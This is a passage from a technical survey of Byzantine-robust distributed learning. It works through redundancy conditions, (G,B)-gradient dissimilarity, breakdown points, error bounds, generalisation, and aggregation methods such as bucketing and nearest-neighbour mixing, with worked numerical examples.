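The floor disappears when G = 0, meaning that every honest user's gradient is zero at the same model. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, describe a condition of this kind called 2f-redundancy. The honest losses satisfy it if every group of n − 2f honest users has the same best model as all n − f honest users together. To keep the argument short, we assume that each such group has only one best model.

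Exact recovery fails without redundancy. Suppose some group of n − 2f honest users has a best model θ′ that differs from the best model for all the honest users together. The f Byzantine users can act like honest users whose losses are all minimized at θ′. Together with that group, they make up n − f users whose best model is θ′, and the server cannot rule out that these are the honest users.

With redundancy, a server that knows every user's whole loss function can always find the honest users' best model. It searches for a group of n − f users in which every n − 2f members have the same best model as the full group. The honest group passes this test, so the search always finds a group. Any other group that passes shares at least n − 2f members with the honest group, and the best model of those shared members is the best model of both groups. This proves that redundancy is sufficient, but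 the search is slow. With 20 users and 3 attackers, there are 1,140 groups with 680 subgroups each.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) relaxes the condition so that the best models may lie up to ε apart. The same search, with the same tolerance, then finds a model within 2ε of the right one, because the best model of the common members is within ε of both.

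Users can satisfy 2f-redundancy and still have different data. If every user's points lie exactly on the line y = 2x, one user may have only small values of x and another only large ones, and each will still find a slope of 2. Redundancy does not allow the users' data to conflict, as they do in the seven-user example, where the three users who sent 0 have the best model 0, but adding two honest users who sent 5 changes the best model to 2. Redundancy requires every honest gradient to be zero at the shared best model. If swapping one member of a group for another honest user never changes the group's best model, the two users must have equal gradients there. All honest gradients are therefore equal, and since they average to zero, each one is zero.

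Karimireddy and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a robust rule and momentum also reaches the exact optimum when G = 0. They expect this condition to hold for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every user's data at once, and in their experiments B² fell as overparameterisation increased. But a single model cannot match two users who complete the same sentence differently, however many parameters it has, unless it also receives information about who is writing. The theorem also requires B² to be below a constant times n/f, so large differences in scale between the users' gradients reduce the number of attackers that the guarantee covers, even though the honest users all agree on the best model.

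### Why the breakdown point can be below one half

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is necessary. No finite G covers the least-squares example with two users, because the gap between their gradients, θ and 0, grows without limit as θ grows. Theory based on G alone therefore gives no guarantee even for ordinary linear regression. Yet robust training succeeded in the paper's regression test with seven honest and three Byzantine users, even though each honest user held only one data point.

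Adding B repairs this for a large class of problems. Suppose that every honest loss is convex, that no honest user's gradient changes faster than at a rate L_max, and that the honest loss has curvature at least μ. Allouah and colleagues prove that (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity then always holds with

$$G^2=\frac{2}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta_*)\rVert^2,\qquad B^2=\frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1,$$

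where θ_* is the best model for the honest users. G² is twice the variance of the honest gradients at that model. B² depends on how steeply the most curved honest loss rises compared with the average in its flattest direction. The formula may overstate B. In the two-user example L_max is 1 and μ is 1/2, which gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

The breakdown point is the Byzantine fraction at which no algorithm can bound the error any longer. For users who satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity it is

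$$\frac fn=\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

When B = 0, this is the familiar limit of 1/2. It falls to 1/3 when B² = 1, 1/4 when B² = 2, 1/10 when B² = 8 and 1/100 when B² = 98.

The proof divides the users into three groups with quadratic losses, which the table gives for a model with one parameter.

| Group | Number of users | Loss of each user |
|---|---|---|
| U | f | α(θ − z)²/2 |
| V | n − 2f | θ²/(2K) |
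| W | f | αθ²/2 |

V is always honest. In one scenario, U is honest as well and W is Byzantine. In the other, W is honest and U is Byzantine. The Byzantine users send exactly the gradients that honest users with the losses in the table would send, so the server receives the same messages in both scenarios. If W is honest, the best model is 0. If U is honest, it is

$$\theta_*=\frac{f\alpha}{(n-2f)/K+f\alpha}\;z .$$

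When K is large, the losses in V are shallow and have little influence, so θ_* is close to z. The server's error then depends on how far away z can be.

The argument is simplest when the losses in V are flat, which is the limit of very large K. Take n = 20, f = 5 and B² = 2. The ten users in V have gradient 0 at every model, perhaps because none of their data involves this parameter. Suppose the five users in U are honest, with gradient α(θ − z). The fifteen honest gradients have mean α(θ − z)/3 and variance 2α²(θ − z)²/9, which is twice the squared mean. They therefore satisfy the condition with B² = 2 and G = 0 for any z. The same calculation applies when W is honest, with 0 in place of z. The best model is z if U is honest and 0 if W is honest. Since z can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on its error.

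For general n and f, the variance in this construction is (n − 2f)/f times the squared mean. The construction is possible when B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently when f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues use slightly curved losses in V and let z grow as the curvature shrinks, but the result is the same.

In the example, fifteen of the twenty users are honest, but ten of those fifteen have no data relevant to the question. Of the ten users who do, five are honest and five are Byzantine, the same tie that makes training impossible when half of all users are Byzantine. Although the honest users don't disagree about anything, their losses fail 2f-redundancy because a group of ten can have no data on the parameter, so its best model is not unique. An honest majority among all users doesn't help if too few honest users have data on some rare matter. The MNIST test by Allouah and colleagues,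 with one digit per user, fits this account, since training failed once more than a quarter of the users were Byzantine.

The theorem describes the worst population that a given B allows. B is an upper limit, so a population that satisfies the condition with B = 0 also satisfies it with B² = 98. When B is large, B and G alone therefore do not determine whether a particular group of users is vulnerable to attackers who make up 1% of it. Part of B may also come from small samples, and more data per user would lower that part.

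### The error below the breakdown point

When f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), the losses in V can no longer be flat, because the variance would exceed the limit. V now anchors the best model to some extent, and z must stay within a finite distance. In both scenarios the honest loss has the same curvature, so a server that chooses the point halfway between the two best models has the same error in each, and any other choice makes one of the errors larger. Allouah and colleagues choose α, K and z to make this error large while keeping to the limits that G and B set. An algorithm can then guarantee that its honest loss is within ε of the minimum only if

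$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\;G^2 .$$

For a non-convex loss, where the aim is a small gradient, the corresponding limit on the squared gradient is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\;G^2 .$$

The factor in front of G² grows quickly as f approaches the breakdown point. For 20 users it takes these values:

| Byzantine users (f) | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for B = 0 | The same for B² = 2 |
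|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/18 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/14 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | no bound exists |

B has little effect on the unavoidable error when there is one attacker, but triples it when there are four. With five attackers there is no guarantee, even though three quarters of the users are still honest.

The case f = 3 with μ = G = 1 shows the effect of B in the proof. For B = 0, all losses have the same curvature, and the two possible best models are 0 and 0.46. For B² = 2, the construction makes the losses in U and W about five times as steep as those in V. This gives the three honest users in U more influence over the honest loss, and the two possible best models are 0 and 0.61. Halfway between them, the honest loss is 0.047 above its minimum, compared with 0.027 when B = 0. These two gaps are 1/8 of the factors 3/8 and 3/14 in the table.

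If the honest users have no conflict, G is zero, and so is this lower bound for any f below the breakdown point. G sets an error floor that any number of attackers can exploit, and B determines how many attackers it takes to raise that floor much higher or to remove any guarantee.

### What robust gradient descent achieves

A lower bound leaves open whether any algorithm can come close to it. Allouah and colleagues prove that the basic training procedure does, if its aggregation rule has a small enough κ. Only one step of gradient descent is needed to see why. Write g for the gradient of the honest loss at the current model and R for the output of the aggregation rule. With the learning rate 1/M, where M again limits how fast the gradient can change, the new honest loss satisfies

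$$L_H(\text{new})\le L_H(\text{old})-\frac{1}{2M}\Big(\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert R-g\rVert^2\Big).$$

The definition of κ limits the squared error ‖R − g‖² to κ times the variance of the honest gradients, and that variance is at most G² + B²‖g‖². Therefore

$$L_H(\text{new})\le L_H(\text{old})-\frac{1}{2M}\Big((1-\kappa B^2)\lVert g\rVert^2-\kappa G^2\Big).$$

If κB² is below 1, the loss keeps falling until the squared gradient is down to κG²/(1 − κB²). If κB² is 1 or more, the inequality guarantees no progress at all, because the rule's error may be as large as the gradient itself. Adding up the inequality over T rounds gives the theorem, for the average squared gradient along the way:

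$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta_t)\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2M\,(L_H(\theta_0)-L_H^*)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

The smallest κ that any rule could have is f/(n − 2f). With this value, the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), which matches the breakdown point exactly. The floor becomes f/(n − (2 + B²)f) times G², which is four times the lower bound on the squared gradient. A rule with this κ would therefore leave almost no room for improvement.

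In 2023, however, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with exactly that κ. They could get within a constant factor of it by first averaging each update with its nearest neighbours, which gives an error of the optimal order but a lower breakdown point. The proofs for the simple rules cover much less. With n = 20 and B² = 2, the condition requires κ to be below 0.5. The upper bound on the trimmed mean's κ in *Fixing by Mixing* is 0.35 for one Byzantine user and 0.84 for two. For either median, the bound is above 4 even with one. A rule could in theory tolerate up to four Byzantine users in this case, but the known bounds guarantee success for the trimmed mean against only one. The true values of κ may be lower than these bounds.

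The guarantee is also loose in other ways. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues derived a version in terms of L_max and μ. They compared it with the results of least-squares regression with 20 honest users, where both quantities can be computed exactly. Once more than a quarter of all users were Byzantine, the predicted error was larger than the loss before training. On a logarithmic scale, the curves of predicted and measured error had similar shapes, so Allouah and colleagues attributed the difference to the constants in the proof.

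The factor 1 − κB² also slows training down. When the honest loss is strongly convex, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-\frac{\mu}{M}(1-\kappa B^2)T},$$

so the server needs 1/(1 − κB²) times as many rounds to reduce it by a given amount. For 20 users and B² = 2, even the ideal κ means 1.75 times as many rounds with three attackers, and three times as many with four. Training did slow down under attack in the regression test with seven honest and three Byzantine users. Whether every algorithm must slow down in this way is a question that Allouah and colleagues leave open.

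### Tighter limits for a given aggregation rule

The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues applies to every algorithm, and so it cannot depend on κ. For a rule whose κ is far above f/(n − 2f), this leaves a wide gap between the error that is unavoidable in general and the error that the upper bound allows. Ruan and colleagues close the gap from below. For any G, B and κ with κB² < 1, they construct a training problem and an aggregation rule for which the squared gradient stays at the order of

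$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

however long training runs.

A sketch with one parameter shows where the expression comes from. Suppose that the variance of the honest gradients is exactly G² + B²g², and that the rule always errs in the same direction by as much as its κ permits. It returns

$$g-\sqrt{\kappa\,(G^2+B^2g^2)} .$$

The model stops moving when this is zero. At that point g² = κ(G² + B²g²), so g² = κG²/(1 − κB²), which is the same floor as in the upper bound.

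With n = 20, f = 3 and B² = 2, a rule with κ = 0.4 still satisfies κB² < 1, but its floor in this sketch is 2G², compared with 3/8 of G² for the ideal κ. This limit depends on a rule built to be as bad as its κ allows, as does the one that Ruan and colleagues prove for noise. The trimmed mean or Krum may therefore do better.

Their analysis also covers gradients computed on random batches, with noise variance σ_g². Without momentum, the floor is of order κ(σ_g² + G²)/(1 − κB²), so a larger B increases both the noise term and the disagreement term. Momentum removes the σ_g² term but leaves the G² term unchanged.

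In a simulation with one parameter, Ruan and colleagues used losses that meet the (G,B) condition exactly and a rule that makes exactly the error that κ permits. All the users were honest. The final error rose with B² for all three values of κ tested (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), and a larger κ narrowed the range of B² that training could tolerate. The condition κB² < 1 puts the upper ends of those ranges at B² = 20, 10 and 5. A server can therefore tolerate more heterogeneity by choosing a rule with a smaller κ, but only until κ reaches f/(n − 2f), where the limit for all algorithms applies.

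## Sampling differences and real differences between users

More data per user lowers only the part of G and B that comes from small samples. Toso and colleagues separate this part from the rest for regression, where the gradients are simple enough to write out in full.

### Three sources of disagreement in linear regression

In the linear model of Toso and colleagues, each honest user i has its own true parameter vector θᵢ. Its data follow y = θᵢ·x + v, where x is a vector of d inputs, y is the label to predict and v is random label noise with variance σᵥ². In every round, the user draws τ fresh data points and computes the gradient of the squared error (y − θ·x)². (The paper allows several labels per point. The formulas here are for one.)

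The paper also assumes that every user's inputs have the identity matrix I as their covariance, so the entries of x are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. In a sample of τ points, the average of xxᵀ is a matrix Sᵢ that is close to I but not equal to it. User i therefore sends

$$\nabla\hat L_i(\theta)=2(\theta-\theta_i)+2(S_i-I)(\theta-\theta_i)-\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i=\frac2\tau\sum_{k=1}^{\tau}v_{i,k}\,x_{i,k}.$$

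The term 2(θ − θᵢ) is the gradient of the user's population loss. If we subtract the honest average from it, θ cancels and 2(θ̄ − θᵢ) remains, where θ̄ is the mean of the honest users' true parameters. The average squared length of this difference is 2Γ, with

$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{|H|^2}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{j\in H}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2 .$$

Γ contains neither τ nor θ, so this disagreement is the same size at every model and no amount of data reduces it.

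The noise term ξᵢ has an average squared length of 4σᵥ²d/τ. The squared length of the remaining term, 2(Sᵢ − I)(θ − θᵢ), also falls as 1/τ, but grows as the model moves away from the user's true parameters.

Suppose a model has one parameter, two honest users have true slopes of 1 and 3, and the labels have no noise. In their samples, the mean of x² happens to be 1.1 for the first user and 0.9 for the second.

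| Model θ | Population gradients | Distance from their mean | Sample gradients | Distance from their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 and 14 | 2 | 19.8 and 12.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 198 and 194 | 2 | 217.8 and 174.6 | 21.6 |

The population gradients are equally far apart at both models, so G = 2 and B = 0 describe them fully. The sample gradients move further apart as they get larger. B measures this increase, so in this example B comes entirely from sampling.

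### The sample threshold and the convergence bound

Toso and colleagues put their result in the (G,B) form. Let Q be the squared gradient of the population honest loss, averaged over T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the variance of the honest gradients, averaged over the same rounds, is at most a constant times

$$\underbrace{\Gamma+\rho^2\sigma_v^2\,\frac{d+\log(2|H|T/\delta)}{\tau}}_{\text{in the role of }G^2}\;+\;\underbrace{\omega^2}_{\text{in the role of }B^2}Q,\qquad \omega^2=C_1(\rho^2+1)^2\,\frac{\log(2|H|T(d+1)/\delta)}{\tau}.$$

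Here ρ is an upper limit on the length of x, and C₁ is a constant.

The convergence proof starts from the descent inequality of the previous section. Robust aggregation adds an error of κ times the honest variance, and the honest mean has a smaller sampling error of its own. Because the variance depends on Q, the resulting bound on Q has Q on both sides, with a coefficient of order ω²(κ + 1/|H|) on the right. If this coefficient is below 1, the term can move to the left. Each user therefore needs at least

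$$\tau\ \ge\ C(\rho^2+1)^2\max\Big\{1,\ \kappa+\frac{1}{|H|}\Big\}\log\frac{2|H|T(d+1)}{\delta}$$

fresh points per round, where C is another constant. Above this threshold, with the learning rate 1/2, Q is at most a constant times

$$\frac{L_H(\theta_0)-L_H^*}{T}+\Big(\kappa+\frac{\omega^2}{|H|}\Big)\Gamma+\rho^2\sigma_v^2\Big(\kappa+\frac1{|H|}\Big)\frac{d+\log(2|H|T/\delta)}{\tau}.$$

The first term vanishes with more rounds and the last with more data per round, but κΓ remains. The paper calls the Γ term irreducible, then adds in parentheses that it vanishes as τ grows, which is true only of the part multiplied by ω². For a rule whose κ is of order f/n, the remaining term has the same order as the (f/n)G² error that Karimireddy and colleagues proved unavoidable.

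When users differ, a single model also has an error that attackers do not cause. The average squared distance between the trained model and the users' own true parameters is Q/4 + Γ/2, so it would still be Γ/2 if Q were zero.

Each of the d entries of x has a mean square of 1, so the average of ‖x‖² is d, and ρ² must be at least d. The required τ therefore grows at least as fast as d². With 100 inputs, that means 10,000 points per user per round, before the constant and the logarithm. Part of this requirement comes from a loose variance estimate in the proof. A tighter estimate, used in the same matrix inequality, would reduce the order to d log d when ρ² is close to d.

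### Whether more data can replace the condition on κ

Toso and colleagues present their threshold as a replacement for Allouah and colleagues' condition that κB² < 1. They argue that any fixed κ is acceptable if users draw enough data, and that a larger κ only raises the amount required.

This is right for their model. Suppose there is one parameter, all honest users have the same true slope, and x is uniform between −√3 and √3, so its mean square is 1. The sample mean of x² then has variance 0.8/τ, so with many honest users B² is about 0.8/τ. A rule with κ = 10 satisfies κB² < 1 once τ is above 8. The older theory can be too pessimistic here. When all users have identity covariance, L_max equals μ, so the formula B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 gives 1, although the true population value is 0.

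But the result depends on the shared covariance. If user i's inputs have a mean square of sᵢ instead of 1, the gradient of its population loss is 2sᵢ(θ − θᵢ). When the true slopes are all equal, the gradients differ only in the factor sᵢ, and

$$B^2=\frac{\text{variance of the }s_i}{(\text{mean of the }s_i)^2}.$$

More data gives each user a better estimate of its own sᵢ but does not bring the sᵢ closer together. In the previous section's example with 20 users, sᵢ is 0 for ten honest users and positive for the other five, so B² = 2 whatever τ is.

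The two papers are consistent because the hard cases of Allouah and colleagues depend on losses with unequal curvature, which Toso and colleagues exclude. As users collect more data, B² falls to its population value, and the condition on κ disappears only if that value is zero.

Toso and colleagues note that whitening, a linear change of the inputs that gives them identity covariance, can satisfy their assumption when the covariance is known and invertible. A single transformation can whiten every user's inputs only if the users already share a covariance. If each user applies its own transformation, its true parameters also change. For example, two users with a slope of 1, whose inputs have standard deviations of 1 and 2, would have slopes of 1 and 2 after whitening. Whitening would thus replace their difference in curvature with a difference in their best models, which Γ includes.

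The theorem also requires fresh data in every round, so that the sampling errors are independent of the current model. A user with 10,000 data points could supply only 10 fresh points per round over 1,000 rounds. Most users would have to reuse their data, a case that Toso and colleagues leave to future work.

### Nonlinear models

The same paper extends the argument to models h_θ(x) that are nonlinear in their p parameters. User i's labels now follow a true function h_{θᵢ}(x) plus noise, and its population gradient is

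$$2\,\mathbb E\big[(h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_i}(x))\,J_\theta(x)\big],$$

where J_θ(x) is the derivative of the model's output with respect to θ. Toso and colleagues assume that all honest users' inputs have the same distribution. When one user's gradient is subtracted from another's, the terms with h_θ(x) then cancel, just as θ did in the linear case. What remains depends on how far apart the true functions are. If J̄ is an upper limit on the size of J_θ, the variance of the population gradients is at most 4J̄²Γ′, where Γ′ is the average of E[(h_{θᵢ}(x) − h_{θⱼ}(x))²] over pairs of honest users.

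The threshold for τ is now of order

$$\frac{\bar J^2}{\mu'}\Big(\kappa+\frac1{|H|}\Big)\Big(p+\log\frac{2|H|T}{\delta}\Big),$$

and a floor of order κJ̄²Γ′ remains after any amount of data. The constant μ′ comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least 2μ′ times the excess of the loss over its minimum. Training then cannot stop at a stationary point with a high loss.

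Two of these assumptions greatly limit where the result applies. Assuming a common input distribution rules out the MNIST test with one digit per user, where the users' images differ completely. Toso and colleagues justify the other assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, by pointing to heavily overparameterised networks, but their threshold grows in proportion to the number of parameters, p. For a million parameters and κ = 0.1, it is about 100,000 fresh points per user per round, even if J̄²/μ′ and the hidden constant are both 1.

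How much of the model the users share also affects which differences persist. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) studies users who learn a common representation of the inputs, while each fits a separate final layer, or head, to their own data. In its analysis, honest users' gradients for the shared part differ less as the representation improves, and differences between the users' parameters leave no fixed bias like Γ.

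### Rare words and heavy tails

Language data contain real differences between users as well as large sampling differences. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a message's style alone is often enough to identify its author, so people's texts must come from different distributions. They treat auto-completion as learning from examples that pair a context with a word. Two users have different labelling functions if they give different endings to "my name is" or to a sentence about the greatest tennis player. Collecting more text from a fan of Roger Federer and a fan of Serena Williams would not remove this difference, only make it clearer.

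Sparse data put each user's gradient about σ√(d/m) from the true one and can also raise B. Suppose all honest users draw their text from the same distribution, in which a certain name makes up one word in 100,000, and one parameter affects only what the model writes after that name. If each user has 10,000 words, users have written the name 0.1 times on average, and about 90% of them have never written it, so their gradient for this parameter is zero.

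If occurrences are independent, the count has a variance of about 0.1, ten times its squared mean, so B² for this parameter is about 10 even though its population value is zero. The breakdown formula then gives a limit of 1/12, or about 8%. Counting users gives nearly the same limit. Only 9.5% of honest users have any data on the name, so Byzantine users who make up about 9% of the total can match them in number and supply a different completion. With a million words per user, B² would be 0.1 and the limit about 48%.

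Such an attack would hardly change the honest loss, because the name is rare, but it could decide what the model writes about a particular person. A larger dataset does not prevent this for every phrase. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that most completions are rare, especially those several words long, so there will always be phrases that few users have written.

Heavy-tailed gradients can make the sampling error fall even more slowly as data is added. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that gradient norms for language data follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a norm above r falls only as r⁻ᵃ for some exponent a. If a is above 2, the error of an average over m points still falls as 1/√m. If a is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error falls only as m^{−(1−1/a)}. For a = 1.5, a hundred times as much data would reduce the error by a factor of 4.6 instead of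 10. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not give the exponent, so the size of this effect for real users remains open. The 1/τ rates of Toso and colleagues do not cover such data, since their proofs require inputs of bounded length and noise without heavy tails.

### Loss on the users' data and loss on new data

The bounds of Allouah and colleagues concern the empirical honest loss, which in their regression test was an average over only seven data points. A low value there says little about an eighth point. Write L̂_H for the empirical honest loss and L_H for the population one. For a trained model θ̂, the expected excess loss satisfies

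$$\mathbb E\big[L_H(\hat\theta)-\min L_H\big]\ \le\ \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[L_H(\hat\theta)-\hat L_H(\hat\theta)\big]}_{\text{generalisation error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\hat L_H(\hat\theta)-\min\hat L_H\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

Most theory on Byzantine users concerns the optimisation error. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study the generalisation error through uniform stability. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one honest data point changes its expected loss on any data point by at most ε, and its generalisation error is then at most ε too. Suppose that each data point's loss is strongly convex with curvature μ and has gradients no longer than C. For robust gradient descent with m points per user, they prove that

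$$\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{2C^2}{\mu}\Big(\sqrt\kappa+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\Big).$$

Their κ satisfies a stricter definition, which counts only the variance in the direction where it is largest. The second term shrinks as users collect more data, but √κ does not. For convex losses without strong convexity, both terms also grow with the number of rounds.

An example with nine users, adapted from a proof by Boudou and colleagues, shows how much one data point can matter. Each data point is a number z with the loss zθ, so its gradient is z. Three honest users hold only the value 1, three hold only −1, and three Byzantine users send 2. The server averages the six gradients with the smallest variance, a rule called SMEA in its general form. It selects 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, whose mean is 1.5. If one honest data point changes from 1 to 0, the Byzantine users see the change in the honest gradients and switch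 to an enormous number, which the rule discards. The server then uses the honest mean, which is close to 0. After T rounds with learning rate γ, the models trained with and without the change are about 1.5γT apart, however many points each user holds.

Attackers who can only poison data cannot do this, because they must fix their datasets before training and their gradients stay within the limit C. For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues find that poisoning worsens stability by a term of order f/(n − f), compared with at least √(f/(n − 2f)) for Byzantine users under SMEA. With 20 users and 7 attackers, these terms are 0.54 and 1.08, ignoring constants. Boudou and colleagues also identify a setting in which the generalisation error is proportional to the stability bound, so the gap there also applies to new data. Their lower bound for Byzantine users covers only f ≥ n/3.

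The √κ term is consistent with the proofs for users who share a distribution. Uniform stability is measured on the worst possible datasets, and the proof replaces the variance of the honest gradients with its largest possible value, C². In the example, half the honest users disagree completely with the other half. When users share a distribution and compute full gradients, the variance typically falls as m grows, so attackers can exploit it less.

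*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) extends the study of generalisation to local differential privacy, which requires users to randomise what they send so that it reveals little about any one data point. As the title indicates, stronger privacy can either raise or lower the generalisation error.

Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, connect the harm more directly to differences between users. They study decentralised training, in which users exchange models with their neighbours instead of a server, and they drop the assumption of bounded gradients because it hides the effect of heterogeneity. In their bound, the part of the generalisation error due to Byzantine users depends on the heterogeneity of the honest users'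 distributions but not on the sample size. Their experiments, which include CIFAR-10, partly support this. Greater heterogeneity often came with a larger generalisation error, and the error was larger under attack than without one. To simplify the theory, however, they set the lowest possible population loss to zero. For losses that cannot be negative, this means one model fits every honest user perfectly, which excludes users who want different endings to the same sentence.

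## Aggregation methods with proven error bounds

When users' distributions differ, no algorithm that works only from their updates can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G². The medians and Krum can do much worse. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove that κ for these three rules is at least 1/3 however small the Byzantine share is, whereas the best possible value, f/(n − 2f), goes to zero as f/n does.

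To see why, suppose 100 honest users send −1 or +1, fifty of each, and one attacker sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. All three rules return +1 because 51 users sent it, so a single attacker causes a squared error equal to the honest variance. A rule with the best possible κ would have a squared error of at most 1/99.

The methods below bring the error closer to the lower bound, mostly by changing the updates before an ordinary aggregation rule combines them. They cannot beat the bound, because no processing of the updates can distinguish two situations that produce the same messages.

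### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s and averages each group. It then applies an ordinary rule, such as the median, to the averages. With the 101 users above and groups of two, about a quarter of the pairs contain two −1s, a quarter contain two +1s, and half contain one of each and average to 0. The median of the pair averages is almost certainly 0, which is the honest mean.

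The average of s honest updates has about 1/s of the variance of a single update. But one Byzantine user is enough to corrupt a whole group, so if f of the n users are Byzantine, the corrupted share can rise from f/n to as much as sf/n. For example, with 100 users, 10 of them Byzantine, averaging in groups of 2 cuts the variance roughly in half but can raise the corrupted share from 10% to 20%.

| Group size (s) | Groups | Variance of an honest group's average | Corrupted groups, on average | Corrupted groups, at most |
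|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | full | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | about 1/2 | 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 25 | about 1/4 | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | 20 | about 1/5 | 42% | 50% |

With groups of five, an unlucky shuffle gives the attackers half of the groups, and then no rule can guarantee anything.

The error bound follows from choosing the largest safe group.

1. As long as the corrupted share of its inputs stays below some limit p, a rule such as the geometric median has a squared error of at most a constant times the variance of the honest inputs.
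2. Bucketing divides that variance by s.
3. The largest safe s is about pn/f.
4. The squared error is therefore at most of order f/n times the honest variance, which is the best possible order.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for the geometric median with any p below 1/2 and for Krum with any p below 1/4. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of d, which they suspect comes from how they measure the variance. In training with momentum, the error floor is of order (f/n)G². When no users are Byzantine, the bound reduces to the usual one for plain averaging, in which the noise term shrinks as 1/√(nT). They note that earlier methods for differing users did not recover this rate, so those methods had weaker guarantees than plain averaging even without an attack.

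The extra computation is negligible. Krum even needs less computation, because it compares every pair of inputs and grouping the inputs in twos leaves only a quarter as many pairs.

Bucketing works only when the Byzantine share is small. Even groups of two require f/n to be below 1/4 for the medians and below 1/8 for Krum. In the example with seven users and two attackers, the only safe group size is one, which only shuffles the updates. The training guarantee for G = 0 also requires B² to be below n/(60cf), where c is a constant that depends on the rule. If c were 1 and one user in a hundred were Byzantine, B² would have to be below 1.67, although the breakdown formula allows values up to 98.

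The bounds also hold only on average over the random shuffles. Allouah and colleagues object that shuffling adds randomness even when every user computes its exact gradient, and that this weakens the method in the worst case. In their MNIST tests, bucketing made the geometric median less accurate under two of five attacks.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), the method in *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then passes the n mixed vectors to an ordinary aggregation rule.

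In the example of seven users who disagree, three honest users send 0, two honest users send 5, and both attackers send 5. Each update has five nearest neighbours.

| Update | Its five nearest updates | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 4 |

The mixed values are 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4. Their median is 4, while the median of the original updates is 5. The honest mean is 2, so the error falls from 3 to 2. The squared error of 4 equals the honest variance of 6 times the best possible κ of 2/3.

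If the attackers were instead two of the users who sent 0, the honest mean would be 4, and the median after mixing would equal it. But even with mixing, no rule can avoid a worst-case error of 1. Mixing also does not help every rule in this example, because the trimmed mean is 3.33 both before and after.

The benefit is much larger when attackers are few. In the example of 101 users above, each user who sent −1 now has the mixed value 0 and each user who sent +1 has 0.02, so the median falls from 1 to 0.02.

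To see why mixing works in general, take any honest user. Its n − f nearest neighbours and the honest group each contain n − f of the n users, so they differ in at most f members. Any Byzantine updates among the neighbours must also be fairly close, since otherwise honest updates would have been nearer. The average of the neighbours is therefore close to the honest mean. Write V for the variance of the original honest updates, yᵢ for the mixed vectors, and ȳ_H for the mean of the honest users' mixed vectors. Allouah and colleagues prove that

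$$\frac1{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert y_i-\bar y_H\rVert^2+\lVert\bar y_H-\bar x_H\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{8f}{n-f}\,V .$$

The first term is the variance that remains after mixing, and the second is the shift in the honest mean that mixing itself causes. In the seven-user example the variance falls from 6 to 0.96 and the mean moves from 2 to 2.8, so the left side is 1.6. If a rule has robustness coefficient κ, its coefficient after mixing satisfies

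$$\kappa'\ \le\ \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

For the medians and Krum, κ is bounded by a constant as long as f/n stays clear of one half. After mixing, their coefficient is of order f/n, and the squared gradient in training falls to order (f/n)G² + 1/T. The constants are large, however. The upper bounds on κ for 100 users are:

| Byzantine users | Best possible κ | Trimmed mean | Median | Median after mixing |
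|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 16.2 |

Mixing lowers the proven bound for the median only if fewer than ten of the 100 users are Byzantine. With seven users, two of them Byzantine, the bound rises from 11.1 to 38.8, even though mixing reduced the actual error in the example. The training guarantee requires κB² < 1, so the bounds on κ also limit how much heterogeneity it covers. With one Byzantine user in 100, the median's guarantee covers values of B² up to about 0.24 without mixing and 2.4 with it, while the best possible κ would allow values up to 98.

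The trimmed mean already has a coefficient of the right order, and mixing makes its proven bound worse. Yet mixing considerably improved its accuracy in tests. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing the average case instead of the worst case might explain this.

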